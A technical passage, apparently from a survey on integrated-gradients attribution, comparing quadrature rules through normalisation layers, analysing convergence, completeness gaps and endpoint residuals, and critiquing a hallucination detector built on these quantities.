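| Trapezoid | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | (−0.086, 0.484) | 9.2% |
| Midpoint | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 1/3 each | (−0.110, 0.439) | 2.1% |
| Simpson | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | (−0.099, 0.449) | 1.5% |
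| Gauss–Legendre | 0.113, 0.5, 0.887 | 5/18, 8/18, 5/18 | (−0.106, 0.447) | 0.06% |

The arithmetic for Simpson's rule is short. The three values of the integrand are

- g(0) = (0, 1)
- g(½) = (−0.12649, 0.37947)
- g(1) = (−0.08944, 0.17889)

and the estimate is

[g(0) + 4g(½) + g(1)]/6 = (−0.59540, 2.69677)/6 = (−0.09923, 0.44946).

The actual change is (−0.10557, 0.44721). The difference has length 0.0067, which is 1.5 per cent of the length of the change.

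Simpson's rule is accurate here because it combines two errors of opposite sign. In the second coordinate, the midpoint gives 0.379, which is 0.068 too low, and the average of the two endpoints gives 0.589, which is 0.142 too high. Simpson's rule gives the midpoint twice the weight of that average, so the errors nearly cancel.

The rules also improve at different rates as the number of steps n grows. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, derive an approximate bound for the left sum:

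error ≲ ½ Σ |g′(αᵢ)| (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)².

With n equal steps, the error of the left sum is a sum of n terms, each containing the factor 1/n², so it falls as 1/n, as does the error of the right sum. For a smooth integrand, the error falls as 1/n² for the midpoint and trapezoid rules, and as 1/n⁴ for Simpson's rule repeated over successive stretches of the path. In the running example, matching the accuracy of three Gauss nodes takes about 18 evaluations with the midpoint rule and about 1,500 with the left sum.

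A Gauss rule with n nodes is exact for polynomials up to degree 2n − 1, the maximum possible for n nodes (*Exactness of quadrature formulas*, 2021). With three nodes it is exact up to degree five, while Simpson's rule, which also uses three, is exact only up to degree three. The one-node Gauss rule is the midpoint rule. The two-node rule uses α = 0.211 and 0.789 with equal weights. Its error in the running example is 1.0 per cent, which is smaller than the error of Simpson's rule, and it needs one fewer evaluation.

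Computing the total change takes one Jacobian-vector product (JVP) per node, in the direction of the whole step. Finding how each component moves the whole output vector takes one JVP per component per node, or 195 for the 65 components of a 32-layer model at three nodes. For a single logit, three reverse passes are enough, because we can average the three gradients and take the inner product of the result with each of the 65 components. All of this is fast in a normalisation layer. In a whole network, each node requires a forward and a backward pass, so the number of nodes largely determines the running time. Simpson's rule has a small advantage when the derivatives at both ends are already available, since only the midpoint is new.

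### Singularities and the rate of convergence

If the integrand were a polynomial, a fixed number of Gauss nodes would give the exact integral. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for a graph neural network (GNN), a type of model that processes data such as molecules. The network squares and adds its internal values instead of using ReLU, so the derivative along the path is a polynomial whose degree depends on the number of blocks. With four blocks the degree is at most 15, so eight nodes give the exact integral. In the paper's tests, the error with eight nodes fell to the rounding limit of 32-bit arithmetic, while the trapezoid and Simpson rules still had visible errors at similar numbers of evaluations. Accuracy on five datasets stayed within about one percentage point of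 a standard network's.

Feng and colleagues had to give up ordinary normalisation to achieve this, because dividing by a statistic of the data does not produce a polynomial. They used a fixed, learned scale for each coordinate instead. No finite number of Gauss nodes is exact for LayerNorm or RMSNorm, but the error still falls geometrically, with each additional node dividing it by roughly the same factor.

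That factor depends on where the integrand's formula breaks down, and we have to include complex values of α in the search. The function 1/(1 + α²) shows why. It is perfectly smooth for every real α, but its formula divides by zero at α = ±i, and this limits how well polynomials can approximate it even on the real line. For a normalisation layer, the breakdown occurs where

‖x(α)‖² + dε = 0.

No point on a real path satisfies this equation if ε is positive. In the notation of the exact formula, where the left side is Aα² + 2Bα + C, the complex solutions are

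α = (−B ± i√(AC − B²))/A.

In the running example, the singularities are at α = −0.5 ± 0.5i. When ε is negligible, the real part is the value of α at which the stream is shortest on the extended line. Here that point is (0.5, −0.5), where the stream has length 0.707. The size of the imaginary part is this length divided by the length of the whole step, 1.414. The singularities are therefore close to the path when the line passes close to the origin relative to the length of the step.

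We use an ellipse to measure how far the singularities are from the path. We first rescale the path to run from −1 to 1, then draw the ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 that passes through the singularities. *Sharp error bounds for Jacobi expansions and Gengenbauer-Gauss quadrature of analytic functions* (2012) calls this a Bernstein ellipse and describes its size by ρ, the sum of its two semi-axes. The ellipse shrinks to the interval itself as ρ approaches 1. According to *Quadrature error estimates for layer potentials evaluated near curved surfaces* (2020), the factor 1/ρ^(2n+1) governs the Gauss error for large n, so each extra node divides the error by about ρ².

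For a normalisation layer, ρ depends on just three lengths. Let ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ be the values of √(‖x‖² + dε) at the baseline and the endpoint, and let δ be the whole step. In the original units, each singularity lies at a distance ℓ₀/‖δ‖ from α = 0 and ℓ₁/‖δ‖ from α = 1. Rescaling doubles these distances, and half their sum is the longer semi-axis of the ellipse. This gives

s = (ℓ₀ + ℓ₁)/‖δ‖ and ρ = s + √(s² − 1).

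In the running example, s = (1 + 2.236)/1.414 = 2.29 and ρ = 4.35, so each added node should divide the error by about 19. The errors with one, two, three and four Gauss nodes are 15.4%, 0.96%, 0.060% and 0.004%, each about 15 or 16 times smaller than the one before. The reduction is less than 19 because the error also contains a factor that grows slowly with the number of nodes. About seven nodes would reach the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. The shares of attention and the MLP have the same singularities as the total, so they converge at the same rate.

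The same calculation shows which paths are hard:

| Path through one normalisation layer | s | Each Gauss node divides the error by about |
|---|---|---|
| Block that moves the stream by 23.8% of its length, directly against it | 7.4 | 220 |
| Running example | 2.29 | 19 |
| Block that moves the stream by 97% of its length, directly against it | 1.06 | 2 |
| Zero baseline, mean square 1, ε = 0.00001 | 1.003 | 1.2 |

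The figures of 23.8 and 97 per cent come from the median block and the first block, respectively, of the video classifiers that Trędowicz and colleagues studied. The table assumes the worst direction for each, so the estimate would usually converge faster for a real update of the same size. For a typical block, two or three nodes are ample.

With a zero baseline, the singularities lie at ±i√(ε/m), where m is the mean square of the endpoint's coordinates. For the values in the table this is ±0.003i, very close to the start of the path. Each extra node therefore removes only about 15 per cent of the error, but a Gauss rule with 50 nodes still estimates the total to within half a per cent, whereas 50 right endpoints gave only 3 per cent of it. The Gauss nodes cluster near the ends of the path, and the first of the 50 is at about α = 0.0006, inside the narrow region where the output changes.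 *Exactness of quadrature formulas* notes that this clustering lets the rule resolve much faster variation near the ends than in the middle. If a path passed equally close to the origin halfway along, each extra node would remove only about 1 per cent of the error.

A more accurate integral does not, however, stop the shares from depending on ε.

### Rougher integrands in whole networks

Other layers can prevent this fast convergence. When a ReLU switches on or off along the path, the derivative jumps. *Exponential sum approximations of finite completely monotonic functions* (2023) sets ρ to 1 for a function with such a jump on the interval, so the geometric convergence rate is lost.

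The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the effect. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the derivative is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, and the true change in f is 1. Gauss quadrature gives 0.83 with three nodes and 0.96 with eight. The estimate depends only on the total weight of the nodes that fall before the break, so careful node placement helps little. Many recent language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, but a smooth function that changes steeply has singularities close to the path and causes similar errors at practical numbers of nodes.

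Swain and Singhi measured the result for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 images. Their measure was the relative difference between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output. They compared evenly spaced nodes with nodes that they had chosen by minimising the bound for the left sum:

| Evaluations | Evenly spaced nodes | Optimised nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% |
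| 32 | 37% | 22% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

With evenly spaced nodes, doubling their number cuts the error by roughly half, or slightly more, about as expected from a left sum. The optimised nodes concentrate around α = 0.1, where the image becomes bright enough for the classifier to recognise and the gradients change fastest. Finding them required 200 images, and the same nodes were then used for the whole dataset. They are substantially more accurate than evenly spaced nodes with 16 evaluations, but no better with 128. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrated nodes where the output changes most. This helped its own variant of the method, which gives extra weight to that region, but made little difference to ordinary integrated gradients.

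Neither technique seems worthwhile for a normalisation layer. A Gauss rule already works well on a smooth integrand, and optimised nodes would have to suit streams of many different lengths and directions.

Recent studies of other networks report needing very different numbers of steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) applied the integral to individual routes through ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, starting from the average ImageNet image. For pictures of pill bottles, the attributions differed from the change in output by 1.8 per cent with 128 steps, 0.9 per cent with 256 and 0.2 per cent with 512. Three other classes had errors between 0.05 and 1.1 per cent at 512 steps. These errors were calculated from averages over the 50 images in a class, so errors of opposite sign may have cancelled and a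 single image could need more steps.

A weather model needed far fewer steps. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) attributed forecasts to past weather, with the long-term average as the baseline. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, four steps recovered a median of 96 per cent of the change in output. Some gaps exceeded 5 per cent, so they recommend eight steps for anyone with a suitable graphics processor, but keep four as the default for speed. Their model copies the most recent value of the forecast variable directly to the output. This makes part of the calculation linear, which probably reduces the number of steps needed.

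*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) used a statistical model for which the exact integral is known, and found that inputs farther from the baseline need more integration steps. We would expect the same in a normalisation layer because, by the expression for s, a longer step δ brings the singularities closer to the path.

For language models, the number of steps can affect a study's conclusions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares attributions within a language model fitted with an adapter, a small set of added weights. Its main result is a difference in how similar certain attributions are. With one step, the difference was 0.06 and its confidence interval included zero. The difference was 0.10 with two or three steps, then rose to 0.31 with four and settled at 0.26 with seven. Comparing only two steps with three would have led a researcher to conclude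 wrongly that the calculation had converged.

The number of steps needed also depends on the use. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used integrated gradients to find words that an attacker had altered to fool RoBERTa, a language model used as a text classifier. The word ranking stopped improving after 25 steps. The F1 score for detecting attacks, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.803 with 10 steps to 0.839 with 100.

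### Software defaults and the 2017 advice

Lundstrom and colleagues report that the original paper on integrated gradients recommended 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. According to Swain and Singhi, the paper also advised developers to check that the attributions sum to within 5 per cent of the change in output, and to add steps if they do not. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 300 steps as its reference for the image classifier AlexNet and found that 128 were enough.

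Software packages have mostly settled on 50 steps, but they use different rules. Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, defaults to Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 steps. It also offers left, right and midpoint sums and the trapezoid rule, but not Simpson's rule. Seldon uses the same Gauss rule and 50 steps in its example for Alibi, an explanation library whose version of integrated gradients works only with TensorFlow and Keras models. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* page describes the trapezoid rule and uses 50 steps in its example. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used a right-endpoint sum with 50 steps as a comparison method for tabular data.

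The accuracy of "fifty steps" therefore depends on the quadrature rule. For one normalisation layer and a realistic baseline, 50 Gauss nodes are far more than necessary, while 50 right endpoints would leave an error of nearly 2 per cent in the running example.

If the user supplies no baseline, Captum uses zero, which is the worst case for a normalisation layer. It returns the "convergence delta", the difference between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output, only if the user asks for it.

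### Doubling the nodes

A correct sum is weak evidence that the individual shares are accurate. In the running example, Simpson's rule puts the MLP's share of the second output coordinate 0.0042 too high and attention's 0.0019 too low. These errors partly cancel, so the total is only 0.0022 too high. Errors can be much larger in the parts of components that are perpendicular to both the baseline and the whole step. These parts cancel in the total, so scaling them wrongly doesn't change the sum. In the running example, the exact formula multiplies them by 0.663, but using the endpoint alone multiplies them by 0.447, a third too low.

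Liu, Ganguli and colleagues found something similar in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With eight steps, the sum over all routes was typically within 1 per cent of the change in output. Yet for 179 of 1,012 images, every route through the neuron they were studying was given a contribution of exactly zero, and this still happened for 38 images with 16 steps. They therefore checked each route's contribution against its value at 512 steps, and found that with 64 steps the typical error was at least a hundred times smaller than the typical contribution.

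A stable ranking of the words does not show that the attributions are accurate either. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the words of a question. It initially used a related method that samples random baselines and random points along the paths. On four test questions, taking more samples left the order of the words almost unchanged, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the values differed by 16 per cent, and their sum differed from the actual change in uncertainty by 0.065. With a zero baseline, the correlation was still 0.984, but the sum was off by 0.64. Ordinary integrated gradients with many more points and a matching prompt as the baseline reduced the largest error on the four questions to about 0.00001.

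The following procedure guards against these problems:

1. For one normalisation layer, compute s from the three lengths. If it is above 2, three Gauss nodes will usually do. If it is close to 1, use the exact formula or a closer baseline. For a whole network, start with 32 nodes or so and expect to need more.
2. Repeat the calculation with twice as many nodes, and compare every component's share, including its sign and size. Achara and colleagues accept a difference of up to 10 per cent in the length of the whole attribution vector, but they chose this limit for their own study and others may need a stricter one.
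3. Compare the sum of the shares with the actual change in output.
4. Carry out both comparisons for each input and each baseline before averaging, so that errors of opposite sign cannot cancel.

The difference between the two runs in step 2 also estimates the error. With a Gauss rule and a smooth integrand, this difference is nearly equal to the coarser run's error. In the running example, the totals from two and four nodes differ by 0.96 per cent, and the two-node error is also 0.96 per cent. With left or right sums, the difference is only about half the coarser run's error, so the finer run still has an error about as large as the difference. The trapezoid rule can reuse the coarser run's evaluations in the finer run, whereas a Gauss rule with twice as many nodes needs all new ones.

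Step 3 is necessary because two runs can agree and both be wrong. With the zero baseline above, a sum over 25 right endpoints recovers 0.7 per cent of the total, and a sum over 50 recovers 3 per cent. The two results differ by little compared with the true change, but both miss nearly all of it. The check is useless for a method whose sum is correct by construction, such as Nguyen's default calculation. When Nguyen instead averaged gradients through a final normalisation layer and the conversion to probabilities, the gap was visible and shrank roughly in proportion to the number of steps, at least while that number was small.

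Using more nodes cannot remove rounding errors. Language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, and the two common formats are bfloat16 and float16. Rounding in bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4 per cent, which is more than the error of three Gauss nodes in the running example. Float16 is more precise but cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so a stream coordinate of 256 overflows when the normalisation layer squares it. Achara and colleagues got infinite or undefined values from one calculation on Llama-2-7B in float16 but not in bfloat16, and they used 32-bit arithmetic for their most accurate integrals. Captum converts the quadrature weights to 32 bits, but this cannot restore digits lost when the model computed the gradients. For a single normalisation layer, converting the stored vectors to 32 bits before computing the shares takes almost no extra time.

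## Measuring the mismatch

Papers on attribution often use "residual" for two different errors. One is the error of the quadrature rule, which shrinks as the number of nodes grows. The other is the error of using the endpoint derivative for the whole path, which extra nodes do not reduce. In the running example with Simpson's rule, the quadrature error is about 1.5 per cent of the actual change and the endpoint error is about 59 per cent.

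### The completeness gap and the endpoint residual

Let Δ be the actual change in the layer's output, Q the path-integrated estimate (the sum of the shares that the quadrature rule gives), and E the change that the Jacobian at the endpoint predicts. The completeness gap is Δ − Q, and the endpoint residual is Q − E.

| Quantity | Vector | Length relative to Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change, Δ | (−0.1056, 0.4472) | 100% |
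| Simpson estimate, Q | (−0.0992, 0.4495) | 100.2% |
| Endpoint estimate, E | (−0.0894, 0.1789) | 43.5% |
| Completeness gap, Δ − Q | (−0.0063, −0.0022) | 1.5% |
| Endpoint residual, Q − E | (−0.0098, 0.2706) | 58.9% |

The gap and the endpoint residual add up to Δ − E, the full error of single-point linearisation. As the number of nodes increases, the gap goes to zero and the endpoint residual approaches 58.5 per cent, a limit that depends only on the layer and the two ends of the path.

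Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness gap of a right-endpoint sum has the same size as the quadrature error of a single integral whose exact value is the total change. They use this result to justify treating the gap as a measure of quadrature error. The same argument works for any rule that uses the same nodes and weights for every component. However, the gap measures only the error in the total, and each share has its own integral and its own error.

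The endpoint residual depends on how the Jacobian varies along the path. With an exact integral and a total step δ, it is

η = ∫₀¹ [J(x(α)) − J(x(1))] δ dα.

If the Jacobian is constant, as in batch normalisation after training, η is zero. For a single output coordinate h(α), integrating by parts gives another form:

η = −∫₀¹ α h″(α) dα.

The factor α gives the most weight to curvature near the endpoint. Curvature of opposite signs can cancel, so a zero residual in one coordinate does not prove that the derivative stayed constant. The cancellation cannot be complete across the whole output of an RMSNorm with unit gain and ε = 0, because by the earlier error formula the relative residual is at least sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle through which the stream turns.

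### The endpoint residual in flow signatures

Jeong and colleagues use the endpoint residual to help detect hallucinations, which here means answers that the context does not support. Their "internal flow signatures" are numerical summaries of how the vector at each token position moves from one transformer block to the next. For each token and block, they calculate the residual as follows:

1. Take the stream vector h before the block's update, the block's total attention output o and its MLP output m. The "injection path" is h + α(o + m), as α goes from 0 to 1.
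2. Multiply o and m separately by the Jacobian of the next normalisation layer at α = 0, 0.5 and 1. Combine the results with Simpson's weights to get one share for attention and one for the MLP.
3. Project both shares onto a subspace of 16 dimensions and add them. The result is Δq.
4. Multiply the whole update, o + m, by the Jacobian at α = 1, and project the result onto the same subspace. This gives Δq_end.
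5. Record η = Δq − Δq_end and the ratio ρ = ‖η‖/(‖Δq‖ + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Each multiplication is a Jacobian-vector product. Step 4 needs no new ones in principle, because the products for o and m at α = 1 are already available from step 2 and add up to the product for o + m. If g(α) is the projected product for the whole update, then

η = [g(0) + 4g(½) − 5g(1)]/6.

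Without the projection, the running example gives ρ = 0.588, compared with 0.585 for the exact integral.

Jeong and colleagues build the 16-dimensional subspace from directions that affect the choice of the next token. At each position and depth, they apply the model's output matrix to the current vector and find the highest-scoring token and the 32 tokens with the closest scores. Each token has a row in this matrix, and the difference between two rows is the direction in the stream that favours one token over the other. They collect these directions over a window of eight blocks and keep the 16 perpendicular axes that best capture them. A new window starts every four blocks.

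### A comparison between two estimates

Jeong and colleagues present Δq as an explanation of the observed movement of the state, and then introduce η as the "residual mismatch". In their formula, η is the difference between two estimates, although the presentation could suggest that it is the observed movement minus Δq. The observed movement does not appear in the formula, so the size of η does not show whether Δq is accurate.

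The ratio can even stay almost the same when the quadrature fails badly. Suppose the stream starts at (1, 0) and a block adds (−2, 0.2), so the path between the two endpoints passes close to the origin. The actual change in n(x) is (−1.98, 0.20). At the midpoint the stream has length 0.1, so the derivative there is large, and Simpson's rule gives (−13.34, 0.00), which is nearly seven times too long. Yet ρ is 0.997 with Simpson's rule and 0.995 with the exact integral, because the endpoint estimate is small compared with either version of Δq.

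The actual change would be easy to compute exactly by applying the same normalisation layer to both ends of the path and subtracting the results. It could then be projected as before. The observed movement that Jeong and colleagues record is not a substitute, because they compare the outputs of two successive normalisation layers, which can have different learned gains, and sometimes use different subspaces for the two.

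With this subtraction, computing ρ would also no longer require the integral, because ρ uses only the sum of the attention and MLP shares. The integral is needed only to divide the change between attention and the MLP. For an RMSNorm with unit gain, negligible ε and no projection, the earlier error formula gives the exact ratio from two lengths and one inner product.

Jeong and colleagues use the separate shares to measure how much each block "turns" the state. They remove the part of each share that lies along the new state, then divide the length of the remainder by the corresponding length for the total. In the running example, the exact shares give ratios of 1.38 for attention and 0.38 for the MLP. Because lengths have no sign, these ratios do not show that the MLP turned the stream back towards its starting direction. The paper does not list the ratios among the inputs to the hallucination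 detector.

### How projection can hide error

A projection discards the parts of both the error and Δq that lie outside the chosen subspace, so ρ can go down or up. Projecting the running example onto a single axis shows how sensitive ρ is to the choice of axis. The table uses the exact integral and measures the angle of the axis from the first coordinate towards the second.

| Axis | Δq | Δq_end | ρ |
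|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (first coordinate) | −0.106 | −0.089 | 0.15 |
| 3.4° | −0.079 | −0.079 | 0 |
| 13.3° | 0 | −0.046 | Limited only by ε |
| 90° (second coordinate) | 0.447 | 0.179 | 0.60 |

The full vectors are the same in every row, with a relative residual of 59 per cent. Along the axis at 3.4 degrees, the residual is zero because that axis is perpendicular to η. The axis ten degrees further on is perpendicular to the actual change, so the relative residual there is very large: a nonzero residual is divided by a number close to zero.

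Such extremes are less likely with 16 axes than with one, but in a stream of 4,096 coordinates the projection still discards 4,080 dimensions. Discarding them is reasonable if only the leading token and its competitors matter. An error in those dimensions could still affect the scores of other tokens or change what later blocks compute.

Jeong and colleagues prove that ρ does not change if we rotate the 16 axes within their subspace; ρ does, however, depend on which subspace we choose. They fit a new one every four blocks, so a rise in ρ between two depths could reflect a change in the Jacobian's behaviour or just a change in the directions examined. Computing the ratio for the full vectors as well would separate these explanations.

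### The results of the hallucination detector

The detector is a small recurrent network that reads eight numbers for each token and block. One is ρ, and the others describe the length and turning angle of the state's movement, the sizes of the attention and MLP outputs before normalisation, the size of Δq, and how much the subspace changes across depth. Jeong and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of four tasks in the HaluEval benchmark and each of five language models. ChatGPT labelled the answers by judging each one against its context.

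The reported metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without a hallucination. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Task | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 61.7% (Mistral) | 76.5% (Qwen2.5) |
| General prompts | 65.2% (Gemma 2) | 69.8% (Qwen2.5) |
| Summarisation | 58.2% (Qwen2.5) | 63.3% (Gemma 2) |
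| Dialogue | 51.8% (Qwen2.5) | 58.1% (Phi-3) |

The signal is modest for the first two tasks and weak for the others. Even in question answering, most flagged answers were false alarms. For Qwen2.5, 38.8 per cent of flagged answers were hallucinations, compared with 15.5 per cent of all answers. For Phi-3, the figures were 14.8 and 13.0 per cent, so flagging an answer added very little information.

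The results don't show whether including ρ helps the detector. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test a detector without ρ, or one with a different quadrature rule. The appendix analyses which groups of inputs mattered, but its groups are movement, attention, MLP, competing tokens and subspace drift, with no separate entry for ρ. Occlusion tests, which blank out inputs to see how the score changes, might have been more informative, but according to the appendix they returned only zeros for two of the model and task combinations.

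Only one comparison isolates part of the method, and it tests a repair step. Jeong and colleagues return to the token where the detector found the strongest sign of trouble, then regenerate the rest of the answer while limiting how far the state moves at one block. They tested this on answers that already had a hallucination label. For LLaMA3 in question answering, the repair reduced the reported hallucination rate from 15.1 to 7.7 per cent. Simply regenerating the text reduced it to 10.8 per cent, and intervening at a random depth reduced it to 10.5 per cent. The detector therefore seems to identify a useful depth, but it chooses that depth using all eight inputs, and the intervention limits only the length of the movement and does not use ρ.

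### Completeness by construction in IG-Lens

A zero completeness gap is reassuring only if the calculation could have produced a nonzero one. The default estimator in IG-Lens, Nguyen's method for dividing a token's probability among layers, always gives a gap of zero, apart from rounding. It only subtracts successive probabilities along the path, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Nguyen therefore gets the same totals with 4 and 64 steps, apart from rounding of about one part in ten million.

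The sum would be exact even if the layers' vectors were meaningless. In the running example, suppose we insert an arbitrary state (0, 5) between the start and the endpoint. The output changes by (−1, 1) from the start to this state and by (0.894, −0.553) from this state to the endpoint. These add up to the actual change, (−0.106, 0.447), even though the model never produced the inserted state.

Nguyen acknowledges that the internal checks confirm only the calculation and cannot show whether the derived "onset layer" is meaningful. The onset layer is the first layer by which a fixed fraction of the token's probability has become readable. The first version of this rule adds up the absolute values of the layers' credits, so it counts a layer as progress even if that layer lowers the probability, as layer 14 did in the Hanoi example, by 0.081 for the word "capital". For evaluation, Nguyen prefers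 a signed version, which requires the running total to reach the chosen fraction and stay there.

Nguyen proposes a causal test of the onset layer but has not run it. Removing the layer where the method places a token's onset, or replacing that layer's activation, should lower the token's probability more than doing the same to a layer with little credit. Nguyen also suggests testing whether onset predicts the most sensitive layer better than existing logit-based methods do, and whether it comes later for harder tokens.

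The causal test could fail even if the attributions are correct. IG-Lens measures how much of a prediction the final normalisation and output matrix can decode from the stream at each depth. It deliberately excludes a layer's effect on the blocks above it, but removing the layer includes that effect. An early layer might supply information that later blocks use but the output matrix cannot yet decode. Removing that layer would cause a large drop despite its small credit. The test would show whether the onset layer is a useful guide for interventions, which is a stronger claim than the sum supports.

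Comparing two methods' completeness gaps is meaningful only if the methods use the same start and endpoint. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) measures completeness between the ends of its own path. For images, that path ends at a normal distribution centred on the image, so the reference value is an average output and not the output for the image itself. Two methods can therefore both have a gap of zero while explaining different changes.

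Some methods include completeness in their definition. *GRALIS* (2026), which combines gradients with the effects of groups of inputs, proves completeness directly from a condition it places on every term. It does not claim that this theorem makes the practical version of the method exactly complete, and it analyses that version's gap separately.

### Correct totals and misleading shares

Even with exact integrals, completeness does not identify the right path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a function that depends only on x₂, which itself depends on x₁. Ordinary integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₂, whereas the paper's method follows the causal relationship and credits x₁ for its effect through x₂. Both sets of attributions sum to the change in output, but ordinary integrated gradients considers only the function's direct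 inputs, while the causal version also accounts for what produced them. Michiels and colleagues evaluated their attributions on simulated data with known causal effects. They compared rankings because the effects themselves need not add up to the change in output.

Another problem is that large attributions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, trained a classifier on points from two interlocking half-moons. Its output was almost constant well inside each moon, but ordinary integrated gradients gave quite different attributions to points there. Some points had a large positive attribution for one coordinate and a large negative one for the other, although the sums were correct. The attributions differed because some of the straight paths ran a long way through the region where the output changes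 steeply.

To exclude such cases, Salek and Enguehard propose "no-cancellation completeness", which requires the absolute values of the shares to add up to the absolute change in output. They argue that a path satisfies this exactly when it is a shortest path under a distance based on the model's gradients.

This requirement is too strong for many functions. For f(x, y) = x − y, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x a share of 1 and y a share of −1, so the absolute values always sum to 2 even though the output does not change. The same kind of cancellation can happen in a normalisation layer. In the second output coordinate of the running example, the exact shares are 0.608 for attention and −0.160 for the MLP. Their absolute values sum to 0.768, compared with a change of 0.447, because the MLP reduces the effect of attention. Heavy cancellation is a reason to inspect the shares, but it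 does not prove that they are wrong.

A correct share can also be a poor guide to the effect of increasing a component further. Suppose the stream starts at (−2, 1) and a single component adds (3, 0), taking it to (1, 1). The second output coordinate rises from 0.447 to 0.707, so by completeness the component's share is +0.260. But making the component 10 per cent longer lowers that coordinate to 0.610. The positive share describes the whole path, along which the stream first shortens and then lengthens, whereas at the endpoint a further addition in the same direction only lengthens it.

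In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this problem for attribution methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, two models can have identical attributions but arbitrarily different behaviour near the input. Someone who sees only the attributions may therefore do no better than chance at predicting whether a small increase in a feature will raise or lower the output. Because the attributions must sum to the change in output from a distant baseline, they depend on the model's behaviour far from the input.

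The theorem matters when a researcher uses the attributions to infer how a whole network behaves. It does not apply to a single normalisation layer with a known formula, since we can directly calculate the layer's response to any change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then evaluating the model many times to answer it. For a very small change at the endpoint, the ordinary derivative is the right tool.

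An attribution method can find influential inputs without satisfying completeness, as Lucatelli and colleagues' tests on weather models illustrate. They replaced the inputs that had the highest attributions with their average values and measured how much the forecast changed. Replacing inputs in the order given by integrated gradients changed the forecast more than replacing them at random. Input times gradient also did well, although its attributions do not sum to the change in output.

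### What each measure can detect

The most extreme case of cancellation in a normalisation layer occurs when the components together change only the stream's length. Let the stream start at (1, 0), and let attention add (0, 1) and the MLP add (1, −1). The stream ends at (2, 0), so n(x) is (1, 0) both before and after. The first coordinate of every share is zero, and the second depends on how we compute it:

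| Method | Attention's share | MLP's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the start | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Derivative at the endpoint | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Simpson's rule | 0.694 | −0.694 | 0 |
| Exact integral | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |

The completeness gap, the endpoint residual and ρ are all zero in every row. Yet the derivative at the start makes both shares 44 per cent too large, and the derivative at the endpoint makes them 28 per cent too small. These errors do not appear in the total because the Jacobian maps the whole step, (1, 0), to zero at every point on the path.

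A nonzero gap proves that at least one share is wrong. With K components, the largest error must be at least the length of the gap divided by K. The gap sets no upper limit on the errors, since errors of any size can cancel.

Computing an endpoint residual for each component would detect the errors in the table. This would add almost no computation, because the method of Jeong and colleagues already produces the necessary vectors. In the original running example, the exact residual is 40 per cent of attention's share and 23 per cent of the MLP's. These ratios measure how far the endpoint derivative is from the path integral for each component, whereas the 59 per cent figure describes only their sum. The ratios still depend on an accurate integral, so it remains useful to check it with twice as many nodes.

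Lucatelli and colleagues report the completeness gap together with the correlation between attributions before and after doubling the number of steps. The gap is needed because the correlation would still be perfect if every attribution were half its correct size, an error that would give a gap of 50 per cent. The correlation can reveal errors that cancel in the sum and so leave the gap small. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, four steps recovered 99.4 per cent of the change in predicted temperature and 98.8 per cent of that in precipitation, and the rankings were nearly the same as with 64 steps.

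| Measure | What a large value indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness gap | Too few nodes, rounding error, a missing component or the wrong baseline output | Errors that cancel between components; an unsuitable path or baseline |
| Endpoint residual of the total | The endpoint derivative gives a different total from the path estimate | Errors in the path estimate; differences that cancel between components or lie outside the chosen subspace |
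| Endpoint residual of each component | The endpoint derivative gives that component a different share | Errors in the path estimate; an unsuitable path or baseline |
| Change in each share when the nodes double | The quadrature has not converged for that component | Errors common to both runs; an unsuitable path or baseline |
| Effect of removing a component | The output depends on that component in its present context | How to divide joint effects; backup components that take over when others are absent |

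## Holding the divisor fixed instead of integrating

Integrated gradients accounts for changes in a normalisation layer's divisor along the path. Many researchers instead hold the divisor fixed at the value the model computed for the input of interest. This makes the layer linear, so each input's share of the output can be computed without a baseline, path or integral. The shares add up exactly to the layer's output, but their sum can be far from the change in output between the baseline and the input.

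### An exact split of the output

Let the stream x be the sum of the components c₀, …, c_K, and let ρ be the layer's divisor at x. For an RMSNorm with unit gain, the frozen denominator gives

share of c_k = c_k/ρ.

These shares sum to the output, x/ρ, for any ε. For LayerNorm, we centre each component first and leave the bias out of the split. In the running example, the shares are (0.447, 0) for the starting vector, (0, 0.447) for attention and (0.447, 0) for the MLP, which are the value shares from the first section.

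Freezing also removes the projection from the Jacobian of n(x) = x/‖x‖, so only the division remains:

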